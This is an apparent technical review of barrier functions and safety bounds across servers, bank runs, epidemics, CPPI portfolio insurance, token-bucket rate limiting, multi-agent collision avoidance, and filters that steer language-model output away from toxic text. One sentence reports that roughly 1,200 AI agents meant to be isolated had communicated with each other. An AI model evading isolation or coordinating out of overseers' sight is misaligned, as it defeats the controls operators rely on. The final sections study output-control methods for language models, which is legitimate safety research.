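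On the server, people's effects add up. Suppose each of 100 users may add a burst of 1 unit plus 0.1 units a minute. Over one minute each can add at most 1.1 units, which is harmless, but together they can add 110, more than the server can hold. To keep the total within 10 units a minute using only individual caps, the operator would have to limit each user to 0.1 units in any minute, even when nobody else is working. A shared queue that admits 10 units a minute limits the total directly. If all 110 units arrive at once, the last job waits 11 minutes, but the server's load is unaffected.

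Where no such queue exists, designers often rely on population statistics. Suppose a bank has 10,000 depositors, each with a 1% chance of withdrawing £100 on a given day. The bank can expect 100 withdrawals. If the depositors decide independently, the standard deviation is about 10, so a day with 150 withdrawals would be extreme and £15,000 in cash would nearly always be enough. The most the depositors could withdraw is £1 million.

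As with the server's users who share a deadline, the smaller figure fails if people act together. If any two depositors' decisions have a correlation c, the variance of the number of withdrawals is

n·p·(1 − p)·(1 + (n − 1)·c)

where n is the number of depositors and p is each one's chance of withdrawing. With c = 0.01, the standard deviation rises from 10 to 100, and a day with 150 withdrawals becomes ordinary. In a bank run the correlation is much higher, because everyone has heard the same rumour. Statistics then offer little protection, and the bank needs a limit on the total or enough cash for most of its depositors.

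### Barrier functions for an epidemic

Control engineers have applied barrier functions to epidemics, whose course depends on millions of choices people make. In 2020, Ames and three co-workers did so for COVID-19, with the strength of interventions such as distancing as the control. They represented behaviour with data on how much people had reduced their movement. Their model matched American case numbers once it included delays for incubation and testing.

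A simple model shows how the method works. Let I be the number of infected people, and let officials want to keep it at or below 10,000, so that h = 10,000 − I. Each infected person infects β others a day and recovers at a rate of 0.1 a day, which means an infection lasts ten days on average. While most people are still susceptible,

dI/dt = (β − 0.1)·I

With α(h) = 0.1h, the barrier condition becomes

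β ≤ 0.1 × 10,000/I

At 5,000 infections, β can be as high as 0.2, so the number of infections can still grow. At 10,000, β can be at most 0.1, so each infected person infects at most one other on average and the number of infections stops rising.

Officials can close schools or ask people to stay at home, but they cannot set β because people decide how many others they meet. One way to model this is to assume that β is always 20% above the target, in which case infections level off at 12,000. This is an error in the strength of the control, like the server that executed only half of each command.

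People may instead add a fixed amount to β however strict the target is, for example by continuing to see their families. If they add 0.02, infections level off at 12,500. If they add 0.1, infections grow without limit in this model, even as the target falls towards zero, because each infected person still infects one other through contacts that officials cannot influence. The model multiplies the disturbance by the number of infected people, so the same change in behaviour does more harm in a large outbreak than in a small one.

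Delay has a larger effect here than it does on the server, for the same reason. Suppose officials see case numbers that are ten days old, and β may return to 0.3, its level without restrictions. Infections can then grow by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4 before officials notice. To keep the true number under 10,000, they would have to act by the time the reported number reaches about 1,350.

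## Bounds on market moves

A person can walk only a limited distance before a robot stops, but a market price can fall by any amount before an investor can sell. An investor who must keep a fund above a minimum value therefore has to decide how large a fall to prepare for. One of the most popular methods in finance for doing this works like a safety filter.

### A floor as a safe set

Let V be the value of a fund and F its floor, the lowest value allowed. The safe set is V ≥ F, and the barrier function is h = V − F, which investors call the cushion. The disturbance is the return on a risky asset, such as a share index. The fund controls how much it holds in that asset and keeps the rest in safe bonds.

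Constant proportion portfolio insurance (CPPI), which dates from the 1980s, holds m times the cushion in the risky asset, where the multiplier m is a constant above 1. Leaving interest aside, if the asset falls by a fraction y before the fund next trades, the fund loses m·h·y and the cushion becomes

h·(1 − m·y)

The floor survives as long as y is at most 1/m, so a fund that wants to survive falls of up to δ can set m = 1/δ. With a wealth of 100 and a floor of 90, the cushion is 10, and the choice of m has these effects:

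| | m = 2 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Money in the risky asset | 20 | 50 |
| Wealth after a 10% rise | 102 | 105 |
| Wealth after a 20% fall | 96 | 90 |
| Wealth after a 30% fall | 94 | 85 |
| Wealth after a 50% fall | 90 | 75 |

The worst-case filter on the server subtracts δ from what it permits, because the other users add load no matter what the agent does. CPPI instead divides the cushion by δ, because a fall in price affects only the money the fund has put at risk, so a fund that holds only bonds is unaffected by the disturbance.

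The fund's safety depends on how far the price falls between two trades. Four consecutive falls of 10% reduce the price by 34%, but a fund with m = 5 that trades after each one still has 90.6. A single fall of 20% uses up the whole cushion. The fund then holds only bonds and misses any recovery, so it is safe but can no longer do what its investors wanted. Smaller swings also cost money. If the price falls by 10% and then fully recovers, the same fund ends at 97.8 because it held less of the asset during the rise than during the fall.

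### Trading at intervals

*Effectiveness of CPPI Strategies under Discrete–Time Trading* (Balder, Brandl and Mahayni, 2005) calculates how often the floor fails when the price moves without jumps but the fund trades only at fixed intervals. Because the floor grows with interest, the exact limit on a price fall between trades is slightly less than 1/m, where m is the fund's multiplier. At 5% interest with monthly trading, a fund with m = 5 survives a fall of 19.7% instead of 20%.

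As with exceedances on the server, a small chance of failure in each interval adds up over many intervals. The table gives the chance of at least one failure in a year for a fund that guarantees its initial investment. Volatility is the standard deviation of the yearly return.

| Multiplier | Trades a year | Volatility 10% | Volatility 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 1.2% | 54% |
| 12 | 48 | under 0.01% | 5.8% |
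| 18 | 12 | 21% | 87% |
| 18 | 48 | 0.15% | 68% |
| 18 | 96 | under 0.01% | 21% |

Balder and colleagues chose high multipliers to make the effects visible. With m = 5, monthly trading and a volatility of 20%, their formula gives a chance of only about 0.06%. But the table shows that a designer can't rely much on a volatility estimate when m is high. At m = 12, the fund can survive a monthly fall of about 8%, which is roughly three standard deviations when the yearly volatility is 10% but only one and a half when it is 20%.

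More frequent trading does not always reduce the risk, either. Each extra interval is another chance to fail, and halving an interval reduces the typical price move within it by only about 30%. With m = 18 and a volatility of 20%, the risk starts to fall only above about 16 trades a year.

The interval between trades probably also explains some failures in *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions for Economics* (van Wijk, 2023). A simulated investor starts with $550,000 and must always keep $500,000 for emergencies. The risky asset grows by 16% a year on average, with a volatility of 11%, and the bank pays 2%. After 15 years the investor spends so much that wealth drops to 10% above the floor. The barrier condition includes a penalty equal to the square of the noise in h, divided by h, so the filter cuts the risky holding as wealth approaches the floor. Van Wijk adopted this version because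 the proof behind an earlier, widely used condition had just turned out to be wrong. Under the new theorem, wealth stays above the floor with probability 1 if the condition holds at every moment.

In 1,000 simulated runs of 40 years each, wealth was above the floor in 99.978% of time steps and below it in about 88. Van Wijk blames the low starting wealth and the large withdrawal, which sometimes left the filter unable to find a permitted holding. But a holding of zero satisfies the condition at any wealth above the floor, since the bank pays interest and there is then no noise, so a permitted holding existed even if the solver did not find it.

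The time steps of 0.1 year are a more likely cause. At the starting wealth, the condition permits about $650,000 in the risky asset, which is more than the investor owns and amounts to a multiplier of 13. If the investor keeps that holding for a whole step, a return 2.7 standard deviations below average would take wealth below the floor. The theorem assumes that the investor reduces the holding continuously as the price falls.

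### Gap risk

In a market without jumps, a fund that trades continuously never breaks its floor, however high m is. Cont and Tankov (2007), in *Constant Proportion Portfolio Insurance in presence of Jumps in Asset Prices*, point out the paradox that if the risky asset earns more than bonds on average, the investor can raise the expected return without limit, and apparently without risk, by raising m.

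Even in this ideal market, a fund with a high multiplier can have a high expected return and still usually earn less than bonds. For m = 18 and a volatility of 20%, Balder and colleagues give an average final value of 1,096 for an initial 1,000. In the same model, half of all such funds end the year below 1,000.2, while bonds alone would pay 1,051. The average is high because a few funds make very large gains.

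In real markets, prices also jump. A company may announce bad news overnight, or there may be no buyer for a thinly traded asset near its last price. However often a fund trades, it still faces gap risk, which is the risk that the price falls past the level at which the fund planned to sell before the fund can trade.

Cont and Tankov calculate this risk for prices whose jumps arrive independently at a constant average rate. Let λ be the average number of sudden falls of 1/m or more in a year. The chance that the fund breaks its floor within T years is then

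1 − e^(−λT)

Smaller jumps and ordinary price movements do not appear in the formula, because a fund that trades continuously can absorb them. If a sudden fall of 20% or more occurs once every 50 years on average, a fund with m = 5 has a 9.5% chance of breaking its floor within five years.

To estimate the rates, Cont and Tankov fitted a jump model to ten years of daily prices for Microsoft and General Motors. A 5% chance of failure over five years corresponds to a multiplier of about 5.5 for Microsoft and 6 for General Motors. The chance of failure is very sensitive to the multiplier m. With the fitted values for Microsoft, it is about 0.2% at m = 4 and about 33% at m = 7. The estimate at m = 4 depends on how likely sudden falls of at least 25% are, and so mostly on the assumed shape of the tail. Cont and Tankov suggest that a manager could choose the jump rates as a stress test instead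 of taking them from the data.

The size of a loss depends on how well the fund has done. Suppose wealth has risen from 100 to 200 while the floor has stayed at 90. With m = 5, the fund now holds 550 in the risky asset, most of it bought with borrowed money. A sudden fall of 30% costs 165 and leaves 35. The same fall would have left 85 when the fund was worth 100. In Cont and Tankov's estimates, funds holding each of the two shares had similar chances of a breach, but the fund with Microsoft shares had a much larger expected loss because it had usually grown more before the jump.

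On the server, a state far from the edge is safer than one near it. Under CPPI, a fall y larger than 1/m breaks the floor at any wealth, and the overrun, h·(m·y − 1), grows with the cushion h. No function of the disturbance alone can bound the overrun, so CPPI is not input-to-state safe for falls of this size. A ban on borrowing limits the overrun by capping the risky holding at the fund's total wealth. With the ban, the fund in the example would have 140 left after the fall.

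In many retail products, the bank bears the remaining risk by guaranteeing the floor and paying for any breach. Some managers pass the risk on through "crash notes", whose buyers receive extra interest but lose part of their money if the underlying portfolio suddenly drops by more than, say, 5%. Trading more often reduces the risk from ordinary movements but adds costs, as Jessen (2014) notes in *Constant Proportion Portfolio Insurance*. Jessen also reports that the option-based portfolio insurance used in 1987, whose selling can push prices down, largely disappeared after that year's crash, while CPPI survived.

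### Drawdown limits and bounds from past returns

Many investors care less about a fixed floor than about drawdown, the fall from the fund's highest value so far as a percentage of that peak. With a drawdown limit of 10%, the floor is 90 when the peak is 100 and rises to 108 when the peak reaches 120.

Hsieh (2026), in *On Control of Drawdown*, proves exactly which holdings keep a fund within a drawdown limit. Suppose the investor knows the set of possible returns for the next period. A holding keeps the fund within the limit for every return in the set if and only if its largest possible loss, including trading costs, is no greater than the cushion. The floor rises when the fund reaches a new peak, but this doesn't breach the limit because the drawdown is then zero. For one asset without trading costs, the theorem gives the CPPI bound, a holding of at most 1/δ times the cushion. Because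 the condition is necessary, no other rule can allow a larger holding and still guarantee the limit for the same set of returns.

With several assets, the shape of the set of possible returns matters because it determines which returns can occur together. Suppose shares fell by 10% on their worst day while bonds gained 2%, and bonds fell by 5% on their worst day while shares lost 1%. An investor with 50 in each loses 4 on the first day and 3 on the second. Bounding each asset's return separately allows for both worst falls on the same day, for a loss of 7.5. Planning for a loss of 4 instead permits a holding almost twice as large, but only if shares and bonds never have their worst days together.

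Hsieh's numerical test uses the smaller kind of set, made up of the 2,910 pairs of daily returns that one fund of American shares and one of long-term American government bonds recorded between January 2015 and July 2026. The simulations draw their returns from the same 2,910 days, so no simulated return can fall outside the set. They test how much a policy earns when returns stay in the set, but provide no evidence about whether future returns will stay there.

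Hsieh's policy earned more than the best policy that keeps a fixed share of wealth in each asset, at every positive drawdown limit tested and over periods of 21, 63 and 252 trading days. However, the fixed-share policy is severely handicapped because it must stay within the limit even if the worst day repeats for the whole period. If the worst daily fall is 10% and the drawdown limit is also 10%, a fixed-share investor can put only 0.42% of wealth in the asset for a 252-day year. Hsieh's condition permits 100% on the first day, because the investor can sell after a loss.

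The history behind the bound is fairly long but supports only a modest claim. By the rule for clean records, 2,910 independent days without a move beyond the bound rule out rates above about 0.1% a day. At that rate, about 23% of trading years would contain at least one such move. The record also starts long after 19 October 1987, when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 20% in a day. An investor who prepares for a worst day of 12% can use a multiplier of 8.3. If that investor had wealth of 100 and a floor of 90, a 20% fall would leave about 83.

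A bound based on a shorter history adapts faster but can shrink at the wrong time. In *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Orra, Choudhary and Thakur (2026) train a neural network to trade 30 stocks and pass its orders through a drawdown barrier. For each stock, the barrier assumes a return one standard deviation below the average of the last 20 days. If returns are normally distributed, about one day in six is worse than the barrier assumes.

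The filter leaves some slack by letting the assumed return use up only a tenth of the remaining drawdown room, or cushion, each day. If a share has an average daily return of zero and a standard deviation of 1%, the fund may hold ten times the cushion in that share and can withstand a one-day fall of 10%. After a calm month that halves the standard deviation, the fund may hold twenty times the cushion and can withstand a fall of only 5%. The fund is therefore most exposed just after a quiet period, and a cap on the number of shares it can trade each day may prevent it from selling quickly.

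Between January 2024 and September 2025, the largest drawdowns ranged from 11% on the British market to 28% on the Taiwanese one. The Taiwanese drawdown would have exceeded every limit that Orra and colleagues tried in a separate experiment on American shares, where the limits ranged from 5% to 20%. Still, removing the barrier on the American market increased the largest drawdown from 18% to 26% and lowered the total return from 54% to 53%. This is good evidence that the barrier reduces losses, but not that it can guarantee a limit on them.

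### Margin, price limits and structure

Clearing houses also rely on records of past prices, but they use them to set initial margin, the deposit they require from each member. A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller of a futures contract, an agreement to trade something at a set price on a later date, and guarantees payment to both. If a member defaults, its margin should cover the price moves that occur while the clearing house closes out its positions. Margin is therefore a reserve of the form δT, like the room the server's agent leaves between checks.

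Clearing houses set margin at a quantile of estimated losses. The international principles of 2012 require a confidence level of at least 99%. The EU's 2013 rules also require 99% for most contracts, and 99.5% for derivatives traded privately instead of on an exchange.

Confidence levels of 99% and 99.5% are too low for a portfolio floor. If a fund takes a one-day bound at 99% as its δ and sets m = 1/δ, its chance of getting through 252 independent days without a breach is 8%, and at 99.5% it is 28%. A clearing house can accept such levels because it loses money only when a large price move coincides with a default, and it has further funds for that case. Large price moves often cause defaults, however, which weakens this argument.

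An exchange can enforce a bound by rejecting orders outside a daily price range. The bound applies to the quoted price and doesn't guarantee a buyer at that price. A fund with m = 5 may therefore be unable to rely on a limit of 10% a day, even though the limit seems to give it twice the protection it needs.

Suppose that bad news reduces what buyers will pay from 100 to 60. The price can fall only to 90 on the first day, and nobody will buy at that price. It falls to 81 on the second day, 72.9 on the third and 65.6 on the fourth, still without buyers. Trading resumes on the fifth day at 60. The fund, which had 50 in the asset, has lost 20 and is worth 80, below its floor of 90. No daily fall exceeded 10%, but the time between trades grew from one day to five. The price limit bounds δ but can lengthen T, and the holder's loss depends on both. A fund with m = 5 stays above its floor after two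 such days without trading, which lower the price by 19%, but not after three, which lower it by 27%.

A trading halt has the same drawback. American stock exchanges close for the rest of the day if the S&P 500 falls by 20%, but investors then have to wait until the next trading day to sell, when prices may open lower.

The last possible source of a bound is the structure of the asset. Under limited liability, a shareholder can lose the whole price of a share but owes nothing more if the company fails, so the law limits the largest possible fall to 100%. A fund with m = 1 and no borrowing therefore keeps its floor without relying on price history or trading again, provided that the bonds pay.

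On 20 April 2020, the American crude oil futures contract for May delivery closed at −$37.63 a barrel, down from $18.27 on the previous trading day. Many people had assumed that the price of oil could not fall below zero. The contract was one day from expiry, and anyone who still held it at expiry would have to accept 1,000 barrels of oil per contract at Cushing, Oklahoma. The pandemic had cut demand for fuel, and the storage tanks there were nearly full or already leased, so holders without storage had to pay others to take the contract from them.

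The assumption would have been correct if holders could throw oil away for free. A barrel that nobody wants still needs a tank, so its owner may pay to get rid of it. The June contract, which left more time to find storage or a buyer, closed above $20 the same day.

The loss of $55.90 a barrel was about three times the previous price. An investor with a wealth of 100 and a floor of 90 who treated zero as the lowest possible price could have held oil contracts worth 10, a multiplier of 1. That investor would have lost about 31 and ended with 69. Investors could not always sell as the price fell. The exchange's operator had announced earlier that month that its systems could handle negative prices, but software at the broker Interactive Brokers did not accept them, and some of its customers could not place orders once the price had passed zero.

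## Bounds on what other programs do

Software has no natural limit on its request rate. A program can submit one job in a second or a million, and its next version may behave quite differently. But its requests usually pass through something the operator controls, such as a gateway or a scheduler, before they reach the server, so the operator can impose a bound there instead of estimating one.

### The token bucket

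The usual device for this is a token bucket. The bucket holds at most σ tokens and gains ρ a minute, discarding any surplus. A job of k units needs k tokens. If the bucket holds enough, the limiter removes them and lets the job through. Otherwise it rejects the job or makes it wait.

If σ = 15 and ρ = 10 for everyone except the agent, the bucket is full after a quiet spell and a 15-unit job can start at once. A 5-unit job straight after it has to wait half a minute for new tokens. A 30-unit job can never be admitted whole.

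In any t minutes, the others can spend only the tokens that were in the bucket at the start, which is at most σ, and the ρt tokens that arrive in the meantime. This enforces the earlier cap of a burst plus a steady rate, so the load they add is at most

σ + ρt

*On Traffic Characterization in Time-Sensitive Networking and Deterministic Networking* (2026) credits this description of traffic to René Cruz. In 1991 he made it the basis of a theory now called network calculus, which engineers use to calculate the longest possible queues and delays in a computer network.

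To choose σ for a given ρ, the operator can replay a log of past traffic through a very large bucket and record the largest number of tokens ever missing from it. That number is the smallest σ at which the limiter would have let every past job through without delay. Like any figure from a log, it is a poor guide to future demand, but the limiter now enforces it on the other programs. If their demand grows, their jobs wait or fail and the server's load stays within the bound.

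### A filter that leaves room for a burst

A bound on the rate alone works poorly for bursts. If 15 units arrive within one second, the rate for that second is 900 units a minute. With δ = 900 and a = 0.5, the worst-case filter would need a reserve of 1,800 units on a machine that holds 100.

With the token bucket in place, the agent can use the filter

u ≤ 0.5(h − 15) − 10

The 15 leaves room for a burst, and the 10 offsets the steady rate, as in the worst-case filter. When the other programs are idle, the agent stops adding load at h = 35. In general, the reserve is σ + ρ/a, which here is 15 + 20 = 35.

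To prove that the load never passes 100, let b be the part of the burst that the others have already used, which is the number of tokens missing from the bucket. It rises by one for every unit they add and falls by 10 a minute as new tokens arrive, but never below zero. So db/dt is at least d − 10, and the others can still add 15 − b units at once. Now define

H = h − (15 − b)

which is the room that would remain after the largest burst still possible. Its rate of change is

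dH/dt = −u − d + db/dt ≥ −u − 10 ≥ −0.5(h − 15)

The disturbance d has cancelled out. Since h − 15 equals H − b, it is no larger than H, so

dH/dt ≥ −0.5H

This is the ordinary barrier condition applied to H. If the server starts with at least as much room as there are tokens in the bucket, H never becomes negative. The real room h is H plus the unused part of the burst, so it never becomes negative either.

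The proof also covers jobs that arrive all at once, which no bound on the rate could cover. A job of k units lowers h by k and raises b by k, so H stays the same.

The allowance of 15 cannot be smaller. Suppose the others add 10 units a minute for a long time and spend only the new tokens, so the bucket stays full. The room then settles at 15, and a 15-unit burst brings the load to exactly 100.

The token bucket splits the disturbance into a burst, which the reserve absorbs, and a steady rate, which the agent has to offset. The agent therefore only needs to be able to shed 10 units a minute, even if the burst arrives faster. When h is below 15, the filter requires a higher rate, but shedding 10 units a minute is enough to keep H from falling.

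An agent that can see the token count can replace the 15 in its filter with the number of tokens left. Suppose the others use their whole burst when the room is 35, which leaves 20. The original filter makes the agent shed 7.5 units a minute to prepare for another burst. But a second burst is impossible until tokens return, so under the modified filter the agent sheds load only as they do.

The bucket should sit as close to the server as possible. If jobs can take up to Δ minutes to travel from the limiter to the server, delayed jobs may arrive together with jobs sent after them. Everything that reaches the server in t minutes left the limiter within some period of t + Δ minutes, so the burst can grow to σ + ρΔ. A delay of up to three minutes raises the burst from 15 units to 45, and the reserve from 35 to 65. The operator can instead put a queue directly in front of the server and release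 10 units a minute from it. The burst then waits in the queue for at most a minute and a half, and the reserve falls to the worst-case filter's 20 units.

### Enforced and declared limits

The proof assumes that the limiter never lets through a job without tokens. Commercial limiters don't guarantee this. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a token bucket in API Gateway, a service that passes requests to its customers' programs. AWS's *Throttle requests to your REST APIs for better throughput in API Gateway* describes the limits as "targets rather than guaranteed request ceilings". In its notes on usage plans, which set limits for individual clients, AWS also warns customers not to rely on quotas to control costs or block access.

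AWS's *Create, configure, and test usage plans using the API Gateway CLI* describes two ways a limit can fail to apply at all. If an internal error prevents the gateway from checking a limit, it serves the request anyway. And if the customer forgot to make a method require a key, clients bypass the limits attached to the keys. Serving requests when the check fails is a sensible default for a web shop, where slow service is better than none. But a server that crashes at 101 jobs needs a limiter that rejects jobs it cannot check, because the limiter may be most likely to fail when traffic is heavy.

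API Gateway also uses one token per request, whatever the request does. A limit of ten requests a minute bounds the load only if something else bounds the load of each request. If one request can make the receiving program call four other programs, the server behind them may receive four times the traffic the gateway counted.

A timeout can supply the missing bound. A job that the scheduler kills after one minute on one processor uses at most one processor-minute. The server has to enforce the timeout, because if only the client stops waiting, the job may keep running and the client may submit it again, which adds load. Similarly, a program limited to £100 per payment can still make a thousand payments, so the operator also needs a cap on the total. Permissions limit which actions a program can take, but a program that lacks a permission may be able to act through one that has it.

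Declared limits describe what another program is supposed to do. Like the server's terms of use, a service agreement in which a partner promises that its software will send no more than 10 units a minute settles who is at fault but does not keep the excess load out. Interface contracts, which specify the messages that programs may exchange, are partly enforced because the receiving program can reject a message with a missing field. But a single message usually doesn't show whether the sender is keeping to a promised rate or whether the values in its fields are correct.

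A declared limit is still useful evidence about normal behavior, and the operator can often enforce it by setting a token bucket to the declared figures. The bucket does not affect a partner that stays within them.

### Adding up many programs

If each of N programs has its own bucket, network calculus gives a safe bound for all of them together, with a joint burst of σ₁ + … + σ_N and a joint rate of ρ₁ + … + ρ_N. *TCP Slice* (2023) uses the same rule to calculate worst-case delays for data flows that share a network. The server's σ = 15 and ρ = 10 could come from 100 programs, each with a burst of 0.15 units and a rate of 0.1.

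The sum of the individual limits is useful only if the number of programs is also limited. Unlike a person, a program can start a hundred copies of itself. If every copy gets its own bucket, the total has no bound, so the bucket should belong to the account that pays for the copies.

When several limits apply to the same traffic, the smallest is the bound. If the other programs' connection can carry at most 20 units a minute, an agent that checks once a minute and can make a full correction needs 20 units of room, instead of the 25 that the token bucket alone would require.

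Sharing can also save capacity without any assumption about how programs behave. He, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *A Novel Admission Control Model in Cloud Computing*, calculate the processing speed needed to finish all work within a given delay, and decide on that basis whether to admit more users. For a token bucket and a delay of D minutes, this speed is the larger of σ/D and ρ. With D = 5:

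| | Burst σ | Rate ρ | Speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 20 | 1 | 4 |
| Program B | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Both, with separate capacity | | | 10 |
| Both, with shared capacity | 25 | 7 | 7 |

Program A needs speed to clear its rare bursts, while program B needs it for steady work. When they share capacity, the speed that handles the steady work also clears the bursts in time. The 7 units a minute are enough even if both programs demand as much work as their buckets allow at the same moment.

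Statistical savings are much larger, but they depend on programs having independent schedules. Suppose that 100 programs each have σ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, and that each submits a one-unit job every ten minutes. If their schedules are independent, an average of 10 units arrive in any given minute, and the chance of more than 25 is about four in a million. But if they all run on the hour and every ten minutes after it, 100 units arrive at once, as with the users who shared a deadline, even though every program stays within its limit.

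Boorstyn, Burchard and colleagues (2000), in *Statistical Service Assurances for Traffic Scheduling Algorithms*, calculate such savings for network links. They allow each data flow to carry the worst traffic its own limiter permits, without assuming a usual pattern. But they assume that the flows are statistically independent, so the timing of one flow's bursts doesn't depend on the others. In their examples, a link that may miss a small fraction of its deadlines can carry many more flows than one that may never miss any, and reducing that fraction further hardly lowers the number of flows it can carry. As the number of flows grows, the capacity needed for each one approaches its average rate.

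These results are strong because they make few assumptions, but they depend heavily on independence. Boorstyn and colleagues warn that independence may fail in a network with several nodes, where flows can become correlated. Programs may also act together because they share a clock, wait for the same database to recover, or are copies of the same code reacting to the same news. Even deliberate attempts to keep programs apart can fail. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 AI agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated. An operator who relies on independence should therefore also enforce a limit on the total.

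### Programs that plan for each other's worst action

Where there is no gateway between the programs, each can run its own safety filter and assume the others will do the worst they can. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (Paine, Long and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to uncrewed boats. Each boat knows the others' positions, headings, and maximum speeds and turning rates. For every other boat, its filter calculates the movement that would close the distance between them fastest, and permits only actions that remain safe if the other boat makes that movement. The boats do not have to share their plans. The theory requires each boat to be able to move away as fast as any other can approach, just as the server's agent has to match the steady inflow.

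Paine and colleagues compared this filter with the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea, which specify how each boat should give way. These rules are a declared limit that covers only encounters between two boats. In the simulations, boats crossed a circle 64 metres wide from different sides at the same time. Two boats coming within 10 metres of each other counted as a near miss, and coming within 3 metres counted as a collision.

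| Method | Near misses per 100,000 encounters | Collisions | Extra distance | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic rules only | 929 | 34 | 3.6% | 22% |
| Worst-case filter only | 174 | 0 | 25% | 24% |
| Both | 13 | 0 | 5.4% | 21% |

The filter alone made the boats take long detours, because it treated every approaching boat as if it might turn towards them. With the traffic rules added, the boats slowed down and gave way early, so the filter intervened less and journeys stayed short. Using declared rules, with a filter for the cases they don't resolve, is a good approach for software too.

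However, the filter was supposed to keep the boats about 15 metres apart, and they still came within 10 metres in 174 encounters. When no action satisfies all the constraints, the filter relaxes them as little as possible. The simulated boats also drifted with wind and waves and turned poorly at low speed. The wide gap between 15 metres and 3 metres probably prevented collisions. All the simulated boats were also trying to avoid each other. In trials on the water that lasted about an hour, the three uncrewed boats avoided a fourth boat, which a person steered as straight as possible, deliberately ignoring the rules at times.

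Planning for the worst case from every other program requires a reserve that grows with the number of programs. Suppose 11 programs share the server, each can add at most 1 unit a minute, and all can shed load freely when the filter requires it. Each program must allow for 10 units a minute from the others, so it stops adding load when 10/0.5 = 20 units of room remain. With 51 programs, the reserve is 50/0.5 = 100 units, and no program may add load even when the server is empty.

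If the 51 programs agree to split the room equally, each can follow u ≤ 0.5h/51. Together they then add at most 0.5h, the same limit the plain filter sets for a single agent, and they need no reserve. But if ten of them ignore the agreement and keep adding 1 unit a minute each, the load settles at about 125.

*Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (Lederer, Noorani and Krause, 2025) combines the two approaches. Each agent first looks for an action that meets the safety condition whatever the others do. If even one agent finds such an action and takes it, the whole system meets the condition at that step. An agent that finds none switches to a back-up rule, which keeps it close to a safe policy that all the agents know and divides the permitted deviation from that policy equally among them. If no agent finds such an action, they all switch, and the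 condition still holds. The agents need to exchange their states but not their intended actions.

Lederer and colleagues expect the worst-case condition to restrict agents mainly near unsafe states, though they acknowledge that it might seem overly conservative. In one simulation, two agents pulled a mass between them towards a target close to the limit. The condition usually had a solution, but mostly had none once an agent came near the limit. Overall, the agents performed about as well as under a central filter that chose all their actions together. In a second simulation, where agents had to avoid each other, making the filter more cautious barely affected performance with two or three agents but noticeably worsened it with four.

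These tests are small, and Lederer and colleagues say that the method generally suits only small groups, because every agent needs the state of the whole system and the worst-case calculation quickly gets harder as agents are added. When no agent has a worst-case action, which typically happens close to the limit, safety depends on every agent following the back-up rule. Relying on this cooperation is reasonable for a team of robots with one owner, but on a server shared by competing companies, a program that doesn't run the filter could break the guarantee in these cases.

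Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions*, reduce the need to share information. Their agents estimate each other's states, and the filter adjusts the barrier condition so that an action based on the estimates also satisfies the original condition. They prove that this keeps the controlled agents safe among uncontrolled ones, and illustrate the result with a simulation.

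### Harms that have no agreed measure

Load, spending and distance all have units. The theorems need such a unit because δ is a bound on a norm, which measures the disturbance's size. Input-to-state safety also guarantees that a small disturbance causes only a small overrun.

This scheme handles wrong but well-formed instructions badly. Suppose a program should send another an instruction to delete all records older than 300 days but writes 30 instead. The error changes one character and passes every format check, yet it deletes an extra 270 days of records. Translating the correct instruction into French would change nearly every word and delete nothing extra. If δ counts changed characters, it is larger for the harmless translation than for the destructive error. Barrier functions inside language models also need a better measure than this.

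The designer can sometimes measure the effect instead. If every deletion uses a token, with σ = 100 records and ρ = 10 an hour, and someone notices the mistake within five hours, the loss is at most 150 records. The bound holds however the mistake arose, and keeping deleted records in a backup for a week could reduce the permanent loss to zero. But the bound limits only the number of records, and one of the 150 could be the only key to an encrypted archive. Misleading advice, or a false summary that another program acts on, often can't be bounded by a similar count, because the harm depends on what the recipient does next.

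## Barrier functions around language models and AI agents

On the server, h measures free room, but text has no such quantity. Researchers who apply barrier functions to a language model, a neural network that writes text, usually train another network to score the text or the model's internal state, and build h from that score. The theorems can then guarantee that the score stays on the right side of a threshold, but a good score doesn't rule out a harmful result. For example, a filter for abusive language would pass a polite message that advises someone to delete their only backup.

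### Controlling the first token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It represents each token in the text so far as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers, which change them. After the final layer, it uses the last token's list to predict the next token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, treat one pass through the layers as the motion of a controlled system, with depth in place of time. The state consists of the lists for all the tokens, y₁ to y_k, and the barrier function is

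h = γ − h₀(y_k)

Here h₀ is a classifier's toxicity score for the text with the predicted token added, and γ is the highest score allowed. The controller acts on a single extra token in front of the prompt and can move that token freely throughout the pass.

This first token influences the last one only through attention, the mechanism by which each token's list draws on the others. The control therefore affects h with a delay, as on the modified server. Silvestre and colleagues use a second-order barrier function,

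h₁ = dh/dt + α(h)

The ordinary barrier condition holds as long as h₁ ≥ 0, so the filter applies a barrier condition to h₁, which the control affects directly.

The paper proves that a suitable control exists for almost every choice of the model's attention parameters. The main requirement is that, on the edge of the safe set and just outside it, some small change to the last token would change the toxicity score. The result is strong because changing one token is enough to steer the whole pass. But the theorem includes no disturbance, places no limit on the control, and applies only if the pass starts inside the safe set. Each new token begins another pass, which must also start inside the safe set. The paper reports no experiments and does not design the controller.

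### A disturbance budget for text generation

The first-token filter allows the score to come arbitrarily close to the threshold, where a small error could push it over. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, keep the same state, control and score, but require h to stay above a positive margin ε. They also choose a higher target level, h_c. Their filter uses a barrier Lyapunov function, which grows without limit as h falls to ε. One example is

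V(h) = ln(h/(h − ε))

When h is below its target, the filter makes V shrink towards V(h_c). For h itself, this means

dh/dt ≥ w(h), where w(h) = β·(V(h) − V(h_c))/|V′(h)|

and β is a positive constant. Between ε and h_c the required rate w is positive, so h has to rise.

Let σ = dh/dt − w(h) be the surplus over the required rate. The control affects σ directly. Without disturbances, the filter ensures dσ/dt ≥ −μ(σ), which is an ordinary barrier condition with σ in place of h and μ in place of α. A surplus that starts at zero or above therefore never becomes negative.

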